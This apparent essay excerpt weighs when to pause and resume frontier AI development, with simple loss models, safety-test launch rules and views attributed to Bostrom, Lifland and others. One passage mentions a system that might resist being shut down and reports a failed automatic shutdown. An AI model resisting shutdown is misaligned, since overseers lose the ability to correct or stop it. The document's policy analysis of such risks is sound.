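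*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop training frontier models, move staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its example does not lead others to pause. This condition limits how far the company can fall behind, but could require it to resume before it knows how to make the next model safe.

Scheduled reviews let people use what they learn during the hold. Suppose d is 0.01 and a judge thinks τ is equally likely to be 1 or 50. The best fixed end date is about two and a half years away, with an expected loss of 0.128. If a review after six months reveals the true τ, the judge can end the hold at once or continue to three years, and the expected loss falls to 0.121. The gain is small because a review does not speed up slow research.

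Bostrom also models a launch decision that depends on repeated safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. A few tests can expose a very risky system but can hardly distinguish between these two. The best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, provided decision-makers act on the results. Leaders who choose a new date at every review could keep postponing the decision, so they should agree on the exit criterion beforehand.

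Partial resumption gives people some of the benefits earlier, so they lose less by waiting for the rest. If existing and specialised AI cut the loss from delay from 0.01 to 0.005 a year, the best hold with τ at 5 would grow from about 7 years to about 10. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of development continuously, going faster when people are comfortable with security and society's resilience and slower when they are not. Lifland treats slow resumption as a fallback. If talks with China failed and its government seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Their pace would then depend on China's, even if alignment research had stalled.

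Being able to stop again makes resuming safer, but only if people notice the problem while they can still act. Suppose they could catch and reverse half of all otherwise catastrophic failures. The starting risk would fall from 20% to 10%, and the best hold with τ at 5 would shrink from 7 years to 3.5. If they were wrong about being able to stop, they would release the system at a true risk of 10%, twice what they should have accepted. OpenAI had an automatic shutdown in September, and it failed. A second stop is a reasonable safeguard for small increases in capability, but it should count for very little in deciding whether to build a system that might resist being shut down.

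Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early and seems pointless afterwards will make it harder to get support for a later one that would do more good. Carlsmith still wants governments to build the means to restrain AI before they know whether they will need them, though he worries that international restraint could concentrate power. Any authority that can stop AI development worldwide therefore needs outside checks on how it uses that power, including when it refuses to let work resume.
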